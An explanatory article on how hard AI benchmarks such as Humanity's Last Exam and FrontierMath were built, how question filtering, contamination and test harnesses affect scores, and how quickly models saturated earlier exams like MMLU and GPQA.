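# Final-exam benchmarks for AI: how they were built to last and how fast scores rose

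## Why harder tests were built, and what they were meant to show

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI models. From 2024 on, several groups built benchmarks meant to stay hard for years, because the older ones had become too easy for models sooner than their builders had hoped. Two are especially well known. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released in 2025. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished, research-level mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in 2024. Apart from corrections, the questions in both tests do not change after release.

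Such a test can be used to compare models, but if it is hard enough, a high score could also be an early sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that handles most intellectual work as well as people do. People disagree about whether any fixed test can provide such a sign for long.

### How a question-and-answer test works

MMLU, for years the standard exam for language models, includes this sample question: "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The choices are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23, and the correct answer is B. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved questions as examples, then the new question and the word "Answer:". The model assigned a probability to each of the four letters, and the researchers took the most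 probable letter as its answer. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Blind guessing earns 25%, so a score of 30% is only slightly better than chance.

Evaluators now usually let the model reason before it answers. For *GPQA Diamond*, a public table of results on a science exam, Vals AI prompts the model to work step by step and finish with a set phrase and a letter, which a short program then finds. Most questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) call for a short written answer. Another language model grades these answers, so a correct fraction still counts when the official answer is a decimal.

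The harness is the software around the model during a test (its prompts, tools, memory and budget), and it can change a score by several points. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath's three lower tiers with a budget of 100,000 tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) and 29% with a budget of 1 million. GPT-5 had exceeded the smaller budget on only 3% of the problems, so some of the four-point gain was probably luck.

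To separate luck from ability, researchers report two figures. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves on a single try, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k tries. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 5% chance per try becomes 81% over 32 tries. On the same FrontierMath problems, GPT-5 had a pass@1 of 29% and a pass@32 of 46%. Epoch AI then drew ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 a hundred more tries at each; it solved none. The gap between 29% and 46% therefore reflects problems that GPT-5 could solve but not reliably, while most of the problems it failed in all 32 tries looked beyond its ability. This reasoning doesn't apply to multiple-choice exams, because a random guesser with four options per question would have a pass@32 of 99.99%.

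### The exams that models outgrew

MMLU itself replaced earlier tests. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, lasted about a year before the top models beat the human score, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted no longer. The AI researcher Jason Wei recalls in *Successful language model evals* that people stopped using both because it had become hard to show big gains on them.

Hendrycks and colleagues aimed for breadth instead. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. The questions covered 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The team thought the test would likely be "an enduring and informative goalpost". The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9%. The team estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where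 they had that figure and an educated guess where they did not.

Scores on MMLU rose faster than forecasters expected. In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported 60% for DeepMind's model Gopher, while 73 competitive forecasters had predicted an average of 57.1% by June 2022. Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 in *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), and its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), claimed human-expert performance on MMLU for the largest of them. A Google product page listed that model's score as 90.0%, compared with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, with a footnote that the prompting differed. The model's lead over human experts was therefore 0.2 points, and the expert figure was partly a guess.

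By then MMLU was close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too near a test's ceiling for researchers to tell them apart by score. The ceiling is the highest score a correct solver could get. It is below 100% when the answer key contains errors, because the grader then marks some right answers wrong. Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the ceiling. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems were faulty. On a test like that, the ceiling is about 93%, so a best score of 90% leaves about three points of headroom.

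Another problem was contamination, in which test questions or answers reach a model through its training data or through web search during the test. MMLU's questions came from the public internet, and its creators also put the whole test online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports contamination in 13.8% of MMLU's questions under a conservative detection rule. When the researchers changed the surface form of questions, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 points overall and 19.8 points in law. Contamination inflated the scores, but by much too little to account for a climb from 44% to 90%.

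The usual defence is a held-out set of questions or answers, which the builders keep from model developers so that they can check scores on unseen material. Phan and colleagues hold back a private set for Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI wrote new problems for FrontierMath under strict data protection (*Thinking Machines*, 2025).

GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, came between MMLU and these newer tests. Rein and colleagues wanted questions that people could not answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts got 34% right after spending over half an hour per question with free use of the web, while people who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% and GPT-4 got 39%. Most evaluators use the "Diamond" subset, 198 questions that the expert checkers answered correctly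 and most of the non-experts did not.

GPQA Diamond remained a useful test until late 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, and a comparison table from Google DeepMind gives it 91.9%, against 88.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other models soon caught up, and 26 scored above 90% in the table that Vals AI updated on 1 September 2026. The top two scored 95.45% and 95.20%, a difference of half of one question. Sampling error alone is about 1.5 points for a score that high on 198 questions. Scores also vary with the test harness. Google reported 86.4% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Epoch AI measured 84.8% in an independent run. A discrepancy of that size matters little when models are twenty points apart, but it is several times the gap between the top two models in the Vals AI table.

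Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and declares the whole approach behind it obsolete, which is to test models on text-only, easily graded tasks that a human expert can do within hours.

### Starting near zero

Builders concluded from this that even the best models should do very badly on a new test at launch. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compared a good benchmark to the small checks that programmers write for code that does not work yet. These checks fail at first, and the failures show where to put the effort. His main example was SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, on which the leading system then scored 12.5%.

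*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that a benchmark is already dead if the top model starts at 80%, and that leading models should start between 0.1% and 10%. It also passes on a suggestion from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, to aim for a figurative "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times better over several generations and still score zero.

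Models scored between 2.7% and 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam in its launch paper, close to the recommended range. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly because they rejected draft questions that existing models could answer.

That filter can make later scores rise even when models haven't improved, and the blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, thinks this misleads people. Suppose a model always solves 600 of 1,000 draft questions, never solves 200, and gets the other 200 right half the time. One round of filtering removes the 600 and about 100 of the last group, leaving a test of 300 questions and a launch score of 0%. If the same model is run again, it will get about 50 of them right, or 17%. Real models repeat many of their mistakes, which weakens the effect, but any randomness in their answers still pushes later scores up.

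Phan and colleagues found that models scored above zero on questions they were supposed to be unable to answer. They attribute this to noise and warn against reading small movements near zero as progress. The first few points gained on a filtered test deserve less weight than later ones.

shash42 would have builders attack their own test before release, by training a model on similar questions and seeing which shortcuts it picks up. The post gives the case of MMMU Pro, a test that pairs questions with images, where a solver can get at least half the answers right without the images. A low launch score would not have exposed that.

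### Ranking models and warning of AGI

A hard test can be used to rank this year's models and measure the gaps between them, or as a canary, with a particular result named in advance as an early sign that AGI is near. El Filali and Bedar draw a similar line between leaderboards and attempts to establish where the field as a whole stands. They consider such attempts the most fragile kind of evaluation, since researchers have no widely accepted way to define reasoning or world knowledge even in people.

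Ranking models and giving early warning require different things from a test. For ranking, the scores have to spread out, so a test on which every model gets zero is as useless as one on which every model gets 95%. In 2020, MMLU could not rank three sizes of GPT-3, up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because all three scored about 25%, the level of guessing. A canary, or early-warning test, can stay at zero for years and still be useful, as long as its score moves at the right time and for the right reason. Researchers can also keep ranking models by switching to a harder test when an old one stops working, but replacing a canary every eighteen months would leave nobody with a fixed sign to wait for.

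MMLU ranked models well for about three years, but it signalled expert-level ability too early. Gemini Ultra passed the estimated expert score in December 2023, yet in January 2025 Phan and colleagues still found a large gap between models and experts on academic questions with definite answers. They write that a high score on their own exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI. Scale AI's results page, *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, includes the same caveat.

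There are four competing views on how long a fixed test can last and what its scores are worth. The first is that a broad exam will last if experts make it hard enough, and Phan and colleagues accordingly designed theirs to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The second is that a test of research mathematics can last. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes a description of FrontierMath's top tier, according to which some problems could remain "unsolved by AI for decades". The third is that models eventually saturate every fixed test. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that the top models' scores had become statistically hard to separate on nearly half of 60 benchmarks. The fourth is that exam scores are poor evidence of general ability, however long the exam lasts. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* strengthens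 this concern. In it, the leaders of a review of more than 400 benchmarks report that the vast majority departed from best practice in at least one of five key areas.

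## The case for a broad expert exam: Humanity's Last Exam

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU and runs the Center for AI Safety, said o1 had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks", according to BusinessWorld's *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful technology*. Days later, on 16 September, his organisation and Scale AI launched an open call for questions hard enough to replace those benchmarks.

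Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) explains that when tests become too easy, researchers can no longer tell a system that aces undergraduate exams from one that can contribute to research. The organisers wanted to measure how far AI still was from expert level across all fields, so they kept the breadth of MMLU but asked specialists to write new questions.

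The organisers did not expect models to fail the new exam forever. When Scale AI announced the first results, Hendrycks recalled his earlier benchmark MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model scored under 10% on it in 2021, and three years later scores had passed 90%. In its version of the open call for questions, Scale AI wrote that future systems will "eventually surpass all static benchmarks which can be created". The Center for AI Safety's version, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, lacks that sentence.

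Phan and colleagues write that Humanity's Last Exam "may be the last academic exam we need to give to models", but that it is far from the last benchmark. The claim covers only closed-ended questions, which have one answer that somebody already knows and that a grader can check. If a model could answer such questions at the limit of what specialists know, researchers would learn little from another exam of the same kind and would have to move on to open-ended work, such as research itself. By this argument, the exam could be the last of its kind even if models passed it within two years.

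The weak point is the assumption that a few thousand questions can reach that limit. A question can have a single checkable answer and still take a specialist days to work out, so somebody can nearly always write a harder closed-ended exam. The builders later dropped the claim. In January 2026 *Nature* published their paper under a new title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The abstract no longer calls the exam "final", and the paper uses the abbreviation HLE in place of the full name. It also states a more modest aim of hastening the move towards benchmarks for more dynamic and open-ended abilities.

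### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers at first planned to gather more than 1,000 questions, according to Nukta's *'Humanity's Last Exam', a very human bid to stump AI*, and gave contributors a little over six weeks, until 1 November 2024. They strongly encouraged contributors to have at least five years' experience in a technical job or to be PhD students or above, because questions by undergraduates had been too easy in early trials. Scale AI told contributors that a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it. Questions had to be original and hard to look up, with an answer that other experts would accept. The organisers ruled out anything related to chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons.

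Scale AI sponsored a prize pool of $500,000. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and contributors with more accepted questions were listed higher. Co-authorship was probably the main reward for most contributors, since there were only 550 prizes. The contributors came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

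Each contributor supplied a question, its answer, a written solution, the subject, and their name and affiliation. Before anyone reviewed the question, an automatic check ran it through four leading models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

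The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the test against the models, fewer than one in five. When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of answer choices, and the altered question had to be tested on the models again. The number of different questions was therefore probably smaller than 70,000.

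Phan and colleagues added two rounds of human review because a question that six models get wrong may simply exploit some weakness of the models without testing advanced knowledge. In the first round, reviewers with graduate degrees from Scale AI's Outlier platform scored questions from 0 to 5 and sent the contributors suggestions. Each question received one to three reviews. Reviewers gave a zero to questions about morality, requests for a proof or an explanation, and anything they could find on the web.

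That left about 6,000 candidates. In the second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers from the first round picked the best of these. They used a scoring guide to mark down questions that were hard only for artificial reasons, such as long calculations that the models had to do without a calculator.

The standard was looser than the phrase "frontier of human knowledge" suggests. Reviewers could accept questions below graduate level if the models failed them, along with a handful of riddles and questions about films and television. Their instructions estimated three to five minutes per review and did not require them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so in practice they often had to trust the contributor's answer. The automatic check could not catch a wrong official answer, because a model that answered the question correctly would count as having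 failed it. The builders later estimated in their own audit that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers.

According to Scale AI, the first public release, in early 2025, had 3,000 questions. The organisers then ran a bug bounty until 21 March 2025, which paid the first person to report each major error. Anyone who posted an error publicly instead of using the official form forfeited the reward. The organisers checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author where that seemed useful.

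The organisers also removed questions that a model could look up. If a model got a question right with web search and wrong without it, a person checked whether the answer was easy to find online, and the organisers deleted the question if it was. Scores were similar before and after this step, so easy lookups had had little effect on them. The check used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity's Sonar, and a stronger search system might have found answers that these missed.

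The organisers replaced some of the deleted questions from a backup pool and fixed the public set at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025. According to Scale AI's results page for the full exam, the public set had 2,700 questions before these last removals, which suggests that the organisers had already cut about 300 from the first release.

The organisers kept the private set apart from the start to catch models that do noticeably better on the public questions. After the release, they accepted thousands of late submissions and built a second private set from them. But outsiders can't yet use either set to judge a model. Scale AI's results page, updated in September 2026, still lists no scores on private questions.

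### What is in the exam

Mathematics makes up 41% of the 2,500 questions. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, the humanities and social sciences for 9%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%. The remaining 9% cover other subjects. Across all categories, contributors named more than a hundred subjects, including classical ballet, chess, musicology and marine biology.

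About 76% of the questions require a short exact answer, and the other 24% are multiple choice with at least five options. Around 14% of all questions require the model to understand an image as well as the text.

The published examples show how specialised the questions are. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a transcription of a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script, and asks for a translation. A third quotes a verse of the Psalms in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant, according to recent research on how medieval scholars pronounced the text. The bird question mostly tests whether the model knows an obscure fact, while the Hebrew question also requires it to apply research to a new line of text.

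The builders deliberately included a large share of mathematics. They wanted problems that test deep reasoning because they believed such reasoning carries over to other academic fields. As a result, the overall score depends far more on mathematics than on any other subject. A ten-point gain in mathematics raises a model's overall score by about four points, while the same gain in engineering raises it by less than half a point.

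### Launch scores and overconfidence

The table below gives the scores of six early models. The first five rows come from the *Nature* version, and the last comes from Phan and colleagues, who tested o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. Both o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model that cannot read images, were tested only on the text-only questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Used to reject draft questions? |
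|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | Yes |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 (text only) | 8.5% | 73% | No |
| o3-mini, high setting (text only) | 13.4% | 80% | No |

The preprint also has slightly higher figures for some models, such as 3.3% for GPT-4o and 9.1% for o1, probably because they come from the 3,000-question version.

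Some of these scores are lower than guessing could earn. Someone who guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions would get up to one in five right, which is up to 4.8% of the whole exam, even with every other question left blank. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that on the full exam. The organisers had picked multiple-choice questions on which the models did worse than chance, so these scores don't show that the models know less than a random guesser.

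The one clearly higher score was o3-mini's 13.4%. Mathematics accounts for most of its 5.6-point lead over o1 on the text-only questions. In that subject, o3-mini got 18.6% of the questions right, compared with 7.4% for o1. In the humanities and social sciences it did worse than o1, with 5.2% against 8.8%, and in computer science both scored 8.4%. Anyone who saw only the overall scores might have mistaken the lead for progress across academic subjects.

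The calibration error in the table measures whether a model knows how likely it is to be right. The evaluators asked each model to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%. If a model is well calibrated, it gets about half of its answers right when it claims 50% confidence, and about nine in ten when it claims 90%. To compute the error, one sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and takes the root mean square (RMS) of the gaps:

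$$\text{RMS calibration error}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Squaring the gaps makes large ones count for more. A model can get almost every question wrong and still have an error of zero if its stated confidence is low enough to match its accuracy in each group.

None of the models tested at launch came close to being well calibrated. GPT-4o's calibration error of 89% is what a model would get if it claimed about 92% confidence in every answer and was right 2.7% of the time. Phan and colleagues take such results as a sign of hallucination, in which a model confidently gives made-up answers.

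Keeping only questions that models got wrong probably makes the models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use. A well-calibrated model that answers 1,000 draft questions with 90% confidence would get 900 of them right, and the automatic check would throw out those 900. If the model repeated its mistakes on the other 100, it would have 90% confidence and 0% accuracy, so its calibration error would jump from zero to 90%. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek R1 wasn't used to select the questions and still had a calibration error of 73%, though its mistakes may overlap with those of the models that were used.

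Calibration has improved in later models. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 50% in the *Nature* version. Some of that improvement comes from higher accuracy, which narrows the gap even if confidence stays the same. But GPT-5's calibration error was 33 points lower than o1's, while its accuracy was only about 17 points higher, so its stated confidence must also have been lower. Scale AI's results page lists two models with nearly equal accuracies, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. A user would have much better reason to trust the first model's statements about its own certainty.

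### Why filtering lowers the launch score

The builders acknowledge that filtering lowered the launch scores. The filter changed the mix of questions without making any question harder, and a simple example shows how much this can affect scores.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 draft questions contains 500 that no current model ever solves and 500 that each current model has a 30% chance of solving on each try. Without any filter, a model should get 150 right, a score of 15%.

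Five models, whose successes and failures are independent, now attempt every question, and any question that at least one of them gets right is deleted. All 500 unsolvable questions remain. A solvable question remains only if all five models fail, which has a probability of $0.7^5$, or about 17%. That leaves about 84 solvable questions, for a total of about 584. A model of the same ability should now get 30% of the 84 right, or about 25 questions, for a score of 4.3%.

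No question has become harder, and no model has become worse. Each of the 84 surviving questions still has a 30% chance of being solved, exactly as before. They have simply gone from half of the test to about a seventh of it. More generally, if a share $h$ of the draft questions is unsolvable and a model solves each of the others with probability $p$, the expected score after $k$ independent filters is

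$$S(k)=\frac{(1-h)(1-p)^k\,p}{h+(1-h)(1-p)^k}.$$

In the example, one filter lowers the score from 15% to 12.4%, and two lower it to 9.9%. Six filters, the number of models that checked the text-only questions, would lower it to 3.2%.

Real models learn from much of the same text and tend to fail on the same questions, so their results are not independent, and a second or third filter removes fewer questions than the formula predicts. If all five filters in the example always succeeded and failed together, they would act as a single filter, and a new model whose successes were independent of theirs would score 12.4%. A new model that shared their mistakes would score lower. The example shows that filtering alone can cut a score by more than two thirds, but not how much of the gap between Humanity's Last Exam and older tests is due to filtering.

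The launch scores are rough evidence of how much the filtering affected results. If the effect was large, the models used to filter questions should have scored lower than comparable models that weren't. On the text-only questions, o1, which was used in the filtering, scored 7.8%, and DeepSeek R1, which wasn't, scored 8.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The much larger lead of o3-mini, which also wasn't used, is more consistent with a large effect, but o3-mini was also newer and particularly strong in mathematics. With so few comparable pairs, these results can't separate the effect of the filter from differences in ability.

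There is still a good argument for filtering, because a test full of questions that models can already sometimes answer would leave less room to see new abilities. Suppose that a new model in the example solves a fifth of the questions that no earlier model could solve, and is no better than its predecessors at the rest. Its score rises from 15% to 25% on the unfiltered test and from 4.3% to 21.4% on the filtered one. The rise is larger on the filtered test because the previously unsolved questions make up most of it. If the new model had instead become twice as reliable on the questions that older models sometimes solved, its score would rise from 15% to 30% on the unfiltered test and only from 4.3% to 8.6% on the filtered one.

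Filtering thus makes the exam more sensitive to the progress its builders cared about, which was models answering questions that they could not answer before. It also makes the launch score a poor measure of the models' absolute level. GPT-4o's score of 3% on Humanity's Last Exam is the share it answered of the questions left after contributors had spent weeks looking for ones that it and its rivals would get wrong, not the share it could answer of expert questions in general.

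### What the builders said a high score would show

In the open call, the organisers presented the exam as a way to measure how close AI was to expert level, and complained that older tests could not identify systems able to contribute to research. The project's contact address was even called "agibenchmark". They claim less in the papers, where they say a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and knowledge of cutting-edge science, but would not by itself indicate independent research ability or AGI. Phan and colleagues explain that the exam consists of structured academic problems, which do not test the open-ended, creative work that research requires.

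Each contributor to Humanity's Last Exam had to choose a problem, make sure it had exactly one answer, and supply everything needed to reach it. A researcher usually has to do these things without knowing whether an answer exists, and choosing a problem worth the effort is often the hardest part. The exam tests a model only on finding the answer. A model could become excellent at that and still be a poor researcher, although one that keeps failing at it would probably struggle with research in the same field.

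The *Nature* version adds the qualification that mathematics, science and engineering are more heavily represented in the exam than other subjects. The phrase "expert-level" also needs care with an exam this broad. Whoever wrote the hummingbird question is an expert on that topic but very likely not on Palmyrene inscriptions or graph theory. A single person who took the whole exam would almost certainly do badly, so a model could outscore every individual human long before it matched the specialists in each subject.

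It is also much harder to show that a model matches the specialists in each subject than the size of the exam suggests. With 2,500 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about two points either way. But only about 100 of them are on engineering, where the margin is about ten points. A model with a true score of 50% in engineering could easily get 42% or 58% on this particular set of questions.

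## The case for research mathematics: FrontierMath

FrontierMath has a few hundred problems, all in mathematics, and a specialist would typically need hours or days to solve one. Humanity's Last Exam is broader, with 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) argues that mathematics is unusually well suited to testing AI. A solution is a long chain of exact steps, each depending on the ones before it. A program can check the result, whereas grading in many other fields requires expert judgement or expensive experiments. Mathematicians can also write problems that nobody has published, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

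The best reason to think such a test could last is that mathematicians can keep making the problems harder, up to the edge of current research. Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam are hard because they depend on obscure facts, which a model can learn by reading more. A good research problem can stay hard even for someone who has read everything relevant.

### The rules for a problem

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the first version, including professors, Fields medallists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, and to have one definite answer that a program could check, usually a whole number but sometimes a matrix or a formula.

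The answer also had to be "guessproof", meaning a solver who skipped the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of getting it right. Reviewers looked specifically for shortcuts.

These rules produce problems unlike those in contests for people. vEnhance (2024), in a blog post also titled *FrontierMath*, writes from experience as an IMO grader that a good contest problem needs a creative idea, little calculation and no specialised knowledge. FrontierMath keeps the first requirement but reverses the other two, because a model can run code and has absorbed much of the mathematical literature. Its problems can therefore be ones that would be unreasonable for someone with only pencil and paper.

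Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for errors and ambiguity and rated its difficulty. The organisers had a random sample reviewed again, and Besiroglu and colleagues report that about 1 in 20 of those problems needed correction. That figure was far too low, since the corrected version of June 2026 fixed errors in 42% of the problems.

### A sample problem

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* gives five sample problems with full solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The second easiest, "Orbit counting of matrix tuples", illustrates the format.

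The problem is to count the sets of four matrices that meet certain conditions. A matrix is a grid of numbers that describes a way of transforming space, and each matrix here has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Applying any one of them twice must change nothing. Some pairs must have the same effect in either order. For the remaining pairs, A and B, applying A, then B, then A must have the same effect as applying B, then A, then B. Sets that differ only in the choice of coordinates count as the same.

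Listing candidates won't solve this problem, because there are infinitely many matrices. The solver has to notice that the matrices follow the same rules as the four moves that each swap two neighbours in a row of five objects. Making the same swap twice restores the row. Swaps that don't overlap can happen in either order, and overlapping swaps follow the A-B-A rule. The author disguised this by numbering the matrices out of order and stating the rules through a condition on multiples of five.

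Mathematicians already know every way in which matrices can imitate the shuffling of five objects. Each way is a combination of seven basic blocks, of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and here the sizes must add up to 1,000. The problem is now one of making change. In how many ways can someone pay 1,000 cents with two kinds of 1-cent coin, two kinds of 4-cent coin, two kinds of 5-cent coin and one kind of 6-cent coin? The answer is the coefficient of $t^{1000}$ in the product

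$$\prod_{d}\frac{1}{1-t^{d}},$$

where $d$ runs over the sizes of the seven coins. That coefficient is 625,243,878,951. A short program can do this last step almost instantly.

A random guess at a twelve-digit number is almost certainly wrong. Partial understanding doesn't help much either, because a solver who forgets one of the blocks gets a completely different number. The grader compares the submitted number with the official one and gives no credit for a near miss.

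Read strictly, however, the published problem has a different answer. Its rules are stated for ordered pairs, so the pair (1, 2) must obey the A-B-A rule and the pair (2, 1) must obey the rule that order doesn't matter. Both rules can hold only if the two matrices are equal. The same goes for the other overlapping pairs, so all four matrices must be identical, and the count drops to 1,001. The official solution clearly applies only one rule to each pair, and a solver who knows the subject would probably realise that this was intended. But the grader would mark the literal answer wrong.

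### From undergraduate problems to Tier 4

Epoch AI divides the problems into tiers by difficulty. Its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes Tier 1 as roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 as graduate level and Tier 3 as research level. The February 2025 version had 300 problems, with 20% in Tier 1, 40% in Tier 2 and 40% in Tier 3. In an earlier version, the split was 25%, 50% and 25%. A single score for these three tiers combines problems that a strong student could solve with ones that are hard even for Fields medallists. Timothy Gowers, one of those medallists, was talking about research-level problems outside his own area when he said he had no idea how to solve the ones he had seen.

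The labels have also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now says the first three tiers go up to "exploratory problems suitable for an advanced graduate student", and it uses the term "research-level" only for Tier 4.

In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 much harder problems that can take experts weeks, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It invited mathematicians to a symposium for the project and asked them to base their problems on a technique from their own research. Such a problem resembles a short research project, except that its author already knows the answer.

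Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes how mathematicians wrote the set. Contributors earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. They signed a nondisclosure agreement and could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, because the organisers worried that emails might end up in a model's training data. In May 2025, thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley for a weekend to finish the set. Working in groups of six, they found ten problems that the model couldn't solve.

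Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting, brought what he considered a good PhD-level problem, and o4-mini solved it in about ten minutes. Ono was a freelance consultant for Epoch AI, so he wasn't a neutral observer. Still, the organisers offered thirty specialists thousands of dollars per problem, and the group produced only ten over the weekend.

Tier 4 thus went through a filter like the one used for Humanity's Last Exam, with the same effect on early scores.

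The format limits how hard the questions can get, because somebody must know the answer and a program must be able to check it. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* says that difficult questions with clean, simple answers are getting harder to write. At Berkeley, the mathematicians were already talking about a "tier five" of questions that even the best of them couldn't solve, which would therefore have no answer key.

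### How a model takes the test

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives the problem, the type of answer expected and a tool that runs Python code. It can reason, run an experiment, look at the output and try again. Each run can last up to 30 seconds, and the tool keeps nothing between runs, so the model has to define everything again each time.

The model has a limit of 1 million tokens, which covers what it reads and what it writes. Once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message. It submits a small Python function that returns the answer within 30 seconds. A correct answer scores one point, and a wrong or missing one scores zero. The prompt includes an instruction to explain the reasoning before submitting, but the explanation does not affect the score.

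Until November 2025 the budget was a tenth of that size. Epoch AI raised it because models had increasingly been running out of tokens, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI reran only a selection of recent, strong models with the larger budget, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable, even on the same problems.

The standard harness has no web search, but Epoch AI allowed searching when its staff tested three models by hand through the models' web apps. It reasoned that the problems aren't online and that looking up papers is a legitimate part of mathematics.

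### How well people do

MMLU's creators had partly guessed their expert score. Epoch AI instead measured human performance by holding a competition in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its *FrontierMath competition* announced the event for 30 March 2025. About forty people took part, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and mathematicians with specialist training. Eight teams of four or five had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. They could search the web and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Each participant received $150, and the winning team received $1,000.

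The organisers chose problems that would test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, because no team could know as much as a model. Seven were general problems that a bright undergraduate could attempt. The other sixteen, all from Tier 3, were in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, to suit the experts who had signed up.

The teams solved 19% of the problems on average, and most scored between 13% and 26%. The combined score, which counts every problem that at least one team solved, was about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, scored 22% and solved only problems that at least one team also solved. In a preliminary run, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini.

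There were only 23 problems, so the model's lead over the average team was less than one problem. The average understates what a well-staffed team could do, because no team had experts in all four advanced fields. The combined score is too generous to the humans, because it counts up to eight human attempts at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI concludes that human performance on these problems was probably between 20% and 30%.

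Human performance on the full benchmark is harder to estimate. Tier 3 made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath at the time. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to correct for this, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same correction would give o4-mini about 37%, though it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI suggests a human baseline of 30% to 50% but admits it isn't sure the method is any good, and the range deserves little confidence.

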